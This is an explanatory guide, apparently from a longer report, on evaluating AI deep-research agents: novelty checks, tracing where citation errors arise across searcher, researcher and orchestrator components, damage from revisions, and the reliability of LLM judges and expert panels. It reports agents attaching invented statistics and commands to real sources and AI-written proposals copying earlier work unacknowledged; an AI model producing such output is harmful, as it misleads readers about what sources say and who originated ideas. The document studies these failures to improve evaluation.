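| New to the reader | A councillor learns that signs alone had no effect in 40 towns | Ask the councillor |
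| A connection that no single source makes | Humps may explain why Studies B and C disagree | Check the facts against each source, then judge the reasoning |
| New to the field | Nobody has published this explanation before | Search for earlier work |

Most research reports need only the first two kinds. The third matters when a report proposes a research idea or uses phrases like "no previous study has". Evaluators should state which kind they are scoring, because a textbook fact can be new to one reader, and a connection that appears in none of a report's sources can be well known to specialists.

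The second kind of novelty conflicts with a strict support check. Neither Study B nor Study C contains the explanation about humps, and the two together don't prove it, because the towns may have differed in other ways. A checker that requires a source for every sentence would reject the most useful sentence in the passage and accept everything in the plain list of results. Developers who train or select systems on citation precision alone therefore encourage reports that list results without explaining them.

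A report can have high citation precision but thin content. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, the version of the researchers' system that used Claude had a citation precision of 94.4%, slightly above a rough estimate of 90% for the human authors, but its sections contained only 30.7% of the essential facts.

The solution is to treat the facts and the inference separately. The report should cite Study B for the signs and Study C for the humps, then mark the comparison as its own with words such as "comparing the two suggests". The evaluator checks that the sources support the two facts and applies the four questions to the inference. Citing Study C for the explanation would misattribute the report's own idea, even if the idea is right.

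### Searching for earlier work

To test whether an idea is new to the field:

1. Write the idea in one or two plain sentences, leaving out any name the report has invented for it. A new name can conceal an old method.
2. Search several databases with different descriptions of the problem and the method. Include older terms and those of neighbouring fields.
3. Take the closest works found, and look through the works they cite and the later ones that cite them.
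4. Compare the idea with the closest work part by part: the problem, each step of the method, and the test. Record which parts match.
5. Ask a specialist what the search missed, and record the date and the databases searched.

A single close match can refute a claim of novelty, but an empty search can't establish one. The earlier work may be missing from the databases, use other terms or be in another language. The strength of the evidence depends on how good the search is:

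chance that earlier work exists after an empty search = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Let p be the chance, before the search, that someone has already published the idea, and d the chance that the search would find it if they had. If p is 50% and d is 60%, then after a search finds nothing, there is still a 29% chance that the idea has been published. If d is 90%, that chance falls to 9%. Testers can estimate d by running the same kind of search for ideas they know to be published, reworded so that the search can't rely on the original terms.

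A language model can speed up the search but may report matches that aren't there, as *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* found. A person should therefore read the supposed match before rejecting an idea.

### Experiments with AI research ideas

Asking experts to rate novelty is easier than searching. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of the same topics. Only about 200 per topic were not near-duplicates, and the agent then ranked them.

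The researchers used a language model to give all the proposals the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference remained statistically significant when the researchers treated each idea, rather than each review, as one data point. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

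Several details weaken the comparison. Of the 49 human writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones, and the change of style did not correct this. The reviewers often disagreed too. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new.

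The same team then tested what happened when people carried the ideas out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each received a randomly assigned idea on a topic they had chosen, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. New reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from:

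| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on all four measures. The AI ideas' final averages were also lower, but with only 43 ideas those differences were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

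The drop in effectiveness scores is easy to explain, since the first reviewers had to predict results that the second group could read. The drop in novelty scores is more surprising. Running an experiment doesn't change what other people have already published, and papers that appeared in the meantime could have affected both groups of ideas. Most likely, a full paper gave reviewers more to judge by, and the proposals had sounded newer than they were.

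A more recent paper, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), examines whether AI ideas as a group resemble the range of ideas in published papers, which ratings of single ideas can't show. It follows up on the earlier experiments but doesn't replicate them. The paper also cites research showing that language models writing reviews focus on technical validity and give novelty less attention than experts do, so an LLM judge may be a poor substitute for the experts in these experiments.

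In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and asked them to look for similarities to existing work. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, matching its method step by step, or borrowed significantly from it. None of these documents acknowledged the original work, and automatic plagiarism detectors were inadequate at catching copied ideas.

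With only 50 documents, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Finding out whether AI copies more than people do would require the same search on human proposals. But the experiment shows that reviewers' instructions matter. A reviewer with half an hour to score several qualities may reward an unfamiliar description, while one whose job is to find the original has a reason to keep looking. Evaluators who want reviewers to judge novelty should therefore ask them for the closest earlier work and a part-by-part comparison before asking for a score.

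## Finding where in the research an error arose

A developer can see from a low score that a report is bad, but not what to repair. If a source doesn't support a sentence, the agent may have seen only part of the page, a summary may have changed the finding, or the model writing the report may have made something up. These faults need different repairs but can produce the same sentence, so someone has to trace the sentence back through the agent's work to find the cause.

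### What to record

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) distinguishes the outside evidence an agent finds by searching and reading from the text it produces when planning, analysing and synthesising. A useful log includes both, along with the model's input at each step.

| What to keep | Example of a fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The plan and the instructions to each agent | The user asked about towns, but the plan covers all roads |
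| Every search query, with its date and results | No query mentioned injuries |
| The text of each page as the model received it | The text stops before the study's results |
| Each agent's notes, with their citations | A note turns a fall in speed into a fall in injuries |
| Every draft, with the feedback on it | A revision deleted a correct sentence |

The log should contain the text of the pages as well as their addresses, because a page may change or disappear before anyone checks it.

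A reviewer can trace a sentence by hand, starting with the material the writer had available. If nothing there supports the sentence, the writer introduced the error. If a note does support it, the reviewer can compare that note with the material behind it, and keep working back until the two don't match or the reviewer reaches the original page.

An error often becomes visible some time after it arose. *DeFA* (2026) presents a tool for tracing failures and gives the example of an agent that retrieved a table of films at step 12, compared two rankings at step 16 and gave the wrong count at step 19. The tool looks for a step where a correct action was possible and would have turned the failure into a success. It selected step 16, which matched the human label.

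Tools for finding where an error arose have often done poorly. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes agent accuracy, which requires identifying only the agent responsible, from step accuracy, which requires identifying the exact step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment with expert-labelled logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Citation errors should be easier to trace, since a checker can compare each sentence with the text it came from.

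### Testing each component against its own inputs

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of tracing. The systems they studied in August 2026 have a searcher that shortens the retrieved pages, a researcher that turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator that assembles the report. The method assumes that each component's inputs are correct and checks only whether its output follows from them and keeps their citations, so that no component is blamed for an error it inherited.

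A language model first discards sentences that need no citation. For each remaining sentence:

1. The model copies out every passage in the component's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. The model works out which citations belong to each passage.
3. It sets aside the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.
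4. It works out which citations belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is a missing citation.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is insufficient citation. Otherwise the sentence passes.

A sentence fails the last step if a note cites two studies for the same fact and the report keeps only one of them, even if that study is enough to support the sentence.

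The method traces an error in the final report to its origin, starting with sentences that aren't supported by the documents they cite. It tests the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator passes, the method next tests whichever component wrote the supporting passages, and continues this way until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

Here is an invented sentence about a city's 20 mph limit. The summary, the note and the report all cite the same page.

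| Stage | Text | Supported by the component's own input? |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | "Average speeds fell by 12%. Injuries fell by 4%, which may be due to chance." | |
| Searcher's summary | "Speeds fell by 12% and injuries fell slightly." | Yes |
| Researcher's note | "Injuries fell by 12%." | No |
| Final report | "Injuries in the city fell by 12%." | Yes |

The page contradicts the final sentence, so the tracing begins. The orchestrator passes because it wrote a sentence that the note supports and kept the note's citation. The researcher fails at step 1 because the 12% in its input refers to speeds, and the method records a hallucination there. The searcher also dropped the warning about chance, but the method doesn't detect omissions.

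If the orchestrator had also lost the citation, the tracing would have stopped there with a verdict of missing citation, without finding the researcher's mistake. The method therefore probably attributes too many errors to the orchestrator and finds too few hallucinations in earlier steps.

### Results for three open systems

Hirsch and colleagues tested Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and a smaller project called TrajectoryKit on 20 tasks. They sampled up to 10 sentences or extracts per component from each task. These are the shares with an error:

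| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts copied from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which drafts the chapters | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components that dealt with one document at a time made few errors. AI-Q's summaries, which combine all the results of a search, did much worse. But they also came from a different search service, so the number of documents may not be the only cause.

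In AI-Q, the researcher had the highest error rate, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose in the orchestrator. Many of the researcher's bad sentences presumably never reached a report, and the order of testing also made errors more likely to be attributed to the orchestrator. Hallucinations made up 30% of the orchestrator's 200 errors and 31% of all traced errors. The rest were citation errors, which are less serious because the information may still be right.

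The other two systems failed differently. MS-Agent's reports had a citation recall of only 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q, but 99% of its orchestrator's errors involved citations. Some reports cited the system's internal notes by their identifiers, which mean nothing to a reader. A developer could fix that without changing the research. TrajectoryKit's overall quality score was close to MS-Agent's, even though its recall was 7.1% and 95% of its errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it.

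TrajectoryKit used the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout, while the other two systems used stronger models for orchestrating than for researching. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains much of the pattern, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

Rewriting can also make a fabrication harder to notice. In one AI-Q run, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity, including commands, and cited the software's real documentation. The orchestrator shortened the procedure to a vague recommendation and kept the citation. A reader would no longer see the false commands, which were the easiest part to check.

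These results suggested two repairs for AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with the extracts they were based on. The other added an instruction for the orchestrator not to use uncited information. On 50 tasks, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and to 69.6% with the instruction. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. Neither repair lowered the quality score.

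The gains in recall are uncertain, because each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. A task-by-task comparison might show a clearer effect, but the paper doesn't give one. Tracing the errors again showed that the instruction had reduced missing citations from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation errors made up a larger share.

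The diagnosis is also uncertain. The method's verdicts matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q. Tracing an error back through two components requires two correct verdicts, which would happen only 58% of the time if each had an independent 76% chance of being right. Given this error rate and the sample of 20 tasks, the method can show where to look for a common fault, but a person should read the log before blaming a component for a particular sentence.

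### What the writer sees and what the search finds

Another way to locate a fault is to change one stage and keep the rest the same. Chaganti did this in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (July 2026) with Qwen3-4B, a small model running on a laptop. The model wrote cited reports on the topics of 63 recent papers, and each report was expected to cite the same sources as the original paper. All of those sources were in the collection that the agent searched, so a report couldn't miss one because the collection lacked it.

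Chaganti varied how many characters of each source the model saw. In half of the runs, the model used sources from its own search, and in the other half it was given the expected papers. "Supported" in the table is the share of cited claims that the cited source backs.

| Characters shown per source | Supported, own search | Supported, papers supplied | Expected papers cited, own search | Expected papers cited, papers supplied |
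|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.6% | 36.7% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| 800 | 55.4% | 51.3% | 39.2% | 62.7% |
| 1,200 | 57.2% | 52.4% | 39.4% | 60.5% |
| 1,500 | 58.1% | 58.0% | 39.6% | 60.4% |

Showing more text improved support but hardly affected which papers the model cited. Supplying the right papers had the opposite effect. The omissions from the model's own searches divide into two parts:

share of expected papers cited = share found by the search × share of those found that the writer cites

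The search found 43.2% of the expected papers, and the writer cited about 92% of those, or about 40% of all the expected papers. Nearly all the loss occurred in the search. But when the writer received all the expected papers, it cited only about 60% of them (last column), so a perfect search would have exposed a new weakness in the writing. This suggests that better searching is not the only remaining way to improve coverage, contrary to Chaganti's conclusion.

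The effect of showing the model more text may mostly show that a writer needs the whole abstract, since even 1,500 characters is only about 240 words and the model always saw the beginning of the document. The support figures also leave out more than half of the sentences, because those had no citation. A second automatic judge confirmed the improvement, but nobody checked the verdicts against human judgments.

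Chaganti also tried repairing shorter reports after the model had written them. Removing unsupported claims raised the share of supported claims from 43.7% to 68.9%, but the share of expected papers cited fell from 38.5% to 26.7%.

### What revision does to correct material

A user who finds a fault will often ask the agent to correct it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, January 2026) tested what happens to the rest of the report. Five agents wrote reports and then received one of three requests: to add or correct one point from the rubric, to change the format, or to reflect on the report and revise it. The researchers counted a point as damaged if the report covered it at least partly before the revision and less well afterward.

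| Agent | Made the requested change to content | Points damaged, content request | Points damaged, format request | Points damaged, "reflect and revise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

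The agents nearly always did what the user asked, but they damaged between a quarter and two fifths of the points they had already covered. Four of the five agents covered less on all three sets of questions, even though the request had named a missing point. Inconsistent judging could explain some of the damage but is unlikely to explain most of it, since the same judge found much less damage after "reflect and revise".

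Citations also got worse. After content requests, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 4 to 27 percentage points for the four agents that give citations. The average number of supported claims in OpenAI's reports fell from 20.6 to 11.4. When asked only to reflect, Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68% of the time.

Giving the revision to a separate model with a search tool reduced the damage from content requests to 10.7% for OpenAI's reports and 9.5% for DR Tulu's. It didn't solve the problem with citations, and the share of supported claims in OpenAI's reports fell even further than before. These agents are no longer current. In a check with OpenAI's stronger o3 agent, content requests damaged 19.1% of points, but the check covered only 10 questions.

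Feedback on the research process improves reports, at least in the first round. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model to infer weaknesses in the research from the criteria a report had met and failed. The model then advised the agent on what to investigate and which kinds of evidence to seek. One round of this advice raised scores by 8 to 15 points on 50 tasks, while asking the agent to reflect without guidance changed them by less than 3. A second round raised one model's score by 4 points and another's by 1, but lowered the third's by 5.

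The advice came from the same rubric that scored the revised reports, so an ordinary user's feedback would probably help less. The framework also rewrote the whole report each time, so it could drop correct material from any part of it. It is safer to keep the old draft, change only the passages that need it, and compare the two versions. The evaluator should then repeat the citation checks on every changed passage, including those the user never mentioned.

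### When to evaluate the process

Auditing a whole run takes a lot of work. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) broke 20 runs into about 8,800 claims, actions and parts of questions for people to check, or about 440 per run. That effort makes most sense for a developer who keeps seeing the same fault and can change the system. It takes less work to check the finished reports first and trace only the sentences that fail. In the experiment by Onweller and colleagues, support fell as agents searched more, and logs could help explain why. Someone with a single report to check will usually learn more by opening its sources.

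Users of commercial products may have little to audit. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the runs from what each service displayed on its website, and Grok showed no planning steps. *MiroEval* measured how well a report's main conclusions could be traced to the recorded research. On text-only tasks, the best of 13 systems scored 63.3 out of 100 and most scored below 55. A low score may mean that the system invented a conclusion, or only that it didn't record the reasoning behind it.

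Where logs are available, good research tends to go with good reports. *MiroEval* found a correlation of 0.88 between systems' process scores and the combined quality and accuracy of their reports. But this correlation is based on averages for 13 systems, three of them made by the benchmark's own developer, so it is of little use for judging a particular report. Kimi K2.5 and Manus had the same process score, 64.2, yet Kimi's reports scored 20 points higher for synthesis and Manus's statements were more often right. Qwen-3.5-Plus had the third-best score for how it conducted the research and the third-worst for synthesis.

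The reverse also happens. In *TRACE* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 answered more questions correctly than any other open model but had the lowest process score among the leading ones. Process scores can be wrong, since LLM judges often miss planted errors in reasoning. The judges may also reward steps that look careful even when the evidence is poor. An agent could make a sensible plan, open all five pages about Ashcombe, record every step and still present the council's 30% figure as five independent findings.

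## Testing the evaluation itself

LLM judges, rubrics and expert panels can all be wrong. Meta-evaluation tests whether an evaluation method measures what it is meant to. The usual approach is to have people assess some of the same reports and count how often the automatic scores agree with their judgments. The result depends on what the people assess, which reports they compare and how well they know the subject. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a March 2026 study by the Allen Institute for AI, varied all three for one benchmark.

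### The benchmark and the experts

The benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, has 200 computer science questions. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on four measures, and the final score is their plain average:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Answer recall (coverage) | The share of a rubric's points that the report contains, with essential points counting double |
| Answer relevance | The share of paragraphs that directly address the question |
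| Citation precision | The share of citations that at least partly support their claim |
| Citation recall | The share of claims that their citations fully support |

*AstaBench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, describes citation measures in which a judge reads the quotations each system supplies from its sources and gives half credit if it has only a source's title. The judge doesn't check that the quotations appear in the sources or that the cited papers exist. A system could therefore score well by inventing both, so the researchers discarded quotations from systems without access to the literature.

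The rubrics combine points made in the answers of ten systems. To find out whether this favours those systems, the researchers removed five of them from the pool one at a time and scored each again. Three systems' scores fell by an average of 2.5 points, and the other two fell by less than one. With rubrics pooled from only four systems, the average drop was 5 points.

For the comparison with people, the Allen Institute hired five experts through a freelance platform. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. They compared reports in groups of three, which gives three pairs per question, under three arrangements:

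| Setting | Questions | Task | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 200, assigned at random | Rank the reports, with ties allowed | 600, each judged by two experts |
| Near-expert | 20, which four of the experts chose as close to their own field | Rate each report on the four measures, then rank | 60 |
| Deep-expert | 25, which all five wrote about topics they knew intimately | Rate each report on the four measures, then rank | 75 |

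Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, and rating them as well took about 90. Such studies are small mainly because they take so much time.

### Agreement on single comparisons

When the questions were assigned at random, two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs. With three possible verdicts, including a tie, chance agreement would be about 33% if all three were equally common. The benchmark's score matched the experts' verdicts on 51.6% of pairs, and on 62.4% of those where the two experts agreed. Agreement was between 51% and 57% when other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, replaced the judge, so the choice of model does not explain the low agreement.

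The closeness of 51.6% and 55.0% doesn't show that the judge is nearly as good as an expert, because a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose four out of five experts prefer report A. A judge that also prefers A agrees with 80% of the experts, but only six of the ten pairs of experts agree with each other, or 60%. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared AI-written research reports. They agreed with each other 58% of the time, and the LLM judge agreed with them 68% of the time. With only ten pairs of reports, the 95% interval for the judge ran from 54% to 80%.

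The experts in the Allen Institute's study also valued different things. One expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. With five experts, the average depends a good deal on who took part.

The way ties are counted also affects the agreement rate. The researchers counted a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner. They report that half credit for such cases would raise agreement between experts from 55.0% to 82.9%. That can't be right, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9%, in which case the experts chose opposite winners on about 17% of pairs.

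The automatic scores are decimals and rarely tie exactly, so the researchers counted close scores as ties. They chose a cut-off that produced about as many ties as the experts did. A different cut-off would give a different agreement rate for the same scores.

### Agreement on the ranking of systems

Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise. The study's final rankings of the six systems were:

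| System | Experts | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The Allen Institute's ScholarQA | 1 | 1 |
| A small model trained on ScholarQA's answers | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI deep research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The experts and the benchmark put 11 of the 15 possible pairs of the six systems in the same order and four in the opposite order, so Kendall's tau is (11 − 4) ÷ 15, or 0.47. The study's main figure is 0.40, presumably an average over the two sets of 100 questions, since one comparison of six systems without ties can't give that value. On the pairs where the experts agreed, the correlation was 0.60.

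Six systems are very few for such a test. A random ranking would match the experts' ranking at least as well as the one in the table about 14% of the time. Three of the four reversed pairs involve Elicit, and without it the correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.70. But there is no neutral reason to leave Elicit out. The researchers suspect that converting all the reports to one format made Elicit's reports look worse to the experts than its own layout would have.

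The choice of systems affected agreement on single comparisons even more:

| Systems compared | Experts agree with each other | Benchmark agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two most different in quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |

The same benchmark could thus show 84% or 43% agreement with experts, depending on which systems it compared. The lower figure is more relevant to someone choosing between two good products. Because the rate depends on the systems compared, published rates from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. The study lists four other benchmarks with rates from 50% to 75%, each based on only three or four systems.

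### Checking one measure at a time

A preference for one report over another reveals little about whether a particular measure works. The near-expert and deep-expert settings show this, because the experts gave both an overall ranking and separate ratings. The table shows how often each automatic measure agreed with each kind of human judgement about which report was better:

| Automatic measure | Near-experts' ranking | Near-experts' rating of the same quality | Deep experts' ranking | Deep experts' rating of the same quality |
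|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

The measure of answer recall agreed with the experts' ratings of coverage more than twice as often as with their overall preferences, so the experts evidently based those preferences on things other than coverage. Judged by overall preferences alone, the measure would look useless.

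The study's conclusion that LLM judges resemble near-experts more than deep experts rests on the bottom row, and the evidence is weak. Agreement fell from 65.0% (39 of 60 pairs) with near-experts to 57.3% (43 of 75) with deep experts, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. The deep-expert setting also had new questions, an additional expert and a different system in place of Elicit. Agreement on answer relevance rose, from 43.3% to 54.7%. A tester should still match the experts to the purpose, since only a specialist is likely to notice that a report on a narrow topic omits an important paper.

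For the citation measures, the experts chose which claims to check, and often picked different ones from those the judge had extracted. In a follow-up, the researchers gave 15 other specialists 80 claims from the reports, with the same citations and excerpts that the judge had used. The judge agreed with the specialists 69% of the time on citation recall and 75% on citation precision. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table, which come from three-way verdicts on pairs of reports.

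The 69% agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the judge's errors, which is more important. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the specialist rejected. If the specialists were correct, the judge wrongly accepted about 26% of all claims and wrongly rejected about 5%, so its citation recall would be about 22 points too high.

The specialists also have to reach their verdicts before seeing the judge's. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read an LLM judge's scores and explanations for 254 criteria, and they called the judge "reasonable" in 97.5% of their verdicts. They found its explanations acceptable, but they might have given different scores on their own. When the Allen Institute's experts reviewed 151 of their disagreements with the judge about relevance, they insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. In the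 other cases, they adopted the judge's answer or called the difference subjective. Some of those changes may have been corrections, but experts can also accept a checker's mistakes, as they did in the DeepFact study.

The study recommends using overall preferences only to rank systems, validating each measure against ratings of the quality it is meant to capture, and reporting how much the experts disagreed. The results support this advice, although a ranking of six systems by five people is rough.

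### How large a sample is needed

A score based on a sample of claims is uncertain even if every verdict is right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error with each score. For a share p of n independent claims, the 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If sources support 80 of 100 claims, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or about 8 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 72% and 88%. This assumes that the tester drew the claims at random from all those of interest, that the results are independent of one another, and that the verdicts are correct.

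Claims from the same report usually break the second assumption. A report that relies on one misread source may repeat the mistake in several claims. If each report contributes m claims, and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same report, the variance grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the 100 claims come from ten reports with ten claims each, and ρ is 0.2. The factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The margin is then 8 × √2.8, or about 13 points, and the 100 claims provide only as much information as about 36 independent ones. The 0.2 is an assumption, and a tester would have to estimate ρ from the data. With just ten reports, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, and the more accurate 2.26 makes the margin 15 points.

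Checking a few claims in many reports is therefore better than checking many claims in a few. Checking two claims from each of 50 reports would give a margin of error below 9 points. Grouping can have a large effect. In one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for it tripled the standard error.

To compare two systems, a tester should give them the same questions and analyse the difference in their scores on each one. If each system's score has a margin of error of 13 points, the margin for the difference between them is about 18 points when they answer different questions, but 13 points when they answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5.

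### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A larger sample doesn't help if the judge is biased. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical testing, where doctors estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires two error rates, which come from claims that people have also labelled:

true rate = (pass rate − share of unsupported claims accepted) ÷ (share of supported claims accepted − share of unsupported claims accepted)

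Suppose a judge passes 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones, and it passes 72% of the claims in a set of reports. The share of claims that are actually supported is then (0.72 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 70%. Out of 100 claims, the judge would pass 63 of the 70 supported ones and 9 of the 30 unsupported ones, for a total of 72.

The raw score is nearly right here because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel. This is a coincidence of the particular rate:

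| True rate | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 54% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% |

The judge scores bad reports too high and good ones too low, so it understates the difference between systems. A real gap of 10 points appears as a gap of 6.

The correction assumes that the human labels are right, that the verdicts are simply yes or no, and that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the new reports as in the labelled sample. The error rates are estimates too, and dividing by 0.60 magnifies their uncertainty. If a tester labels 200 randomly chosen claims to estimate them, and all claims are independent, Lee and colleagues' formula gives these approximate margins for the corrected 70%:

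| Claims the judge scores | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 17 points |
| 1,000 | 9 points |
| Unlimited | 8 points |

If the 200 labelled claims came from the reports under test, the human labels alone would give a margin of about 6 points. For a single system, a judge this inaccurate therefore adds nothing to the correction method beyond what the labels provide. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tried on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. On an easier benchmark, however, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth using.

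*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to account for grouped data and judge errors together. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then randomly sampled from the 82 reviewed papers, varied the two error rates within their uncertainty, and computed the corrected result. They repeated this 10,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 95% of results.

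### When the tested system changes

Labelling is easier to justify if one set of labels can serve for many systems, but that works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for all of them. Suppose sources support 70% of the claims in both system A's reports and system B's. The judge accepts 90% of the supported claims from either system, but B writes more convincingly, so the judge accepts 50% of its unsupported claims, compared with 30% of A's. The pass rates are then 72% for A and 78% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives the right answer for A, 70%, but gives (0.78 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 80%, for B. The correction widens B's false lead from 6 points to 10.

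Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case of this with biology exam questions. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind in its raw verdicts. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49, so the corrected result was wrong but looked certain.

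Fiedler subtracts the share of wrong answers a judge accepts from the share of right answers it accepts, which gives 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, a warning sign that was visible beforehand. A tester should therefore compute this number separately for each system and drop the shared correction if the values clearly differ.

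Labelling a sample from each system is safer than using a shared correction. One method bases its estimate for each system on that system's human labels and uses the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers only to refine it. In the biology test, this method put the right model ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Even similar values don't guarantee that a shared correction will give a good result. In mathematics, the two models were almost equal and the warning signs were mild, but the shared correction still produced a clear winner.

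### When the judge changes

Developers often have to replace a judge because its provider withdraws the model. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that this happened to the judges for ScholarQA-CS2 and for a test of complete research projects. The new ScholarQA-CS2 judge gave comparable scores, but the new judge for research projects was notably stricter, for example about fabricated results. Ai2 rescored the earlier results to keep its leaderboard fair.

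A newer judge is not always stricter, or better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same proposals for machine learning research. They then looked at which proposals each version would put in the top 30%:

| Replacement | Top 30% that changed | Change beyond the judge's own variation | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
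| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | 12 points | Became more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | 35 points | Fell for weak proposals and rose for strong ones |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 14 points | 93% of proposals got the same score |

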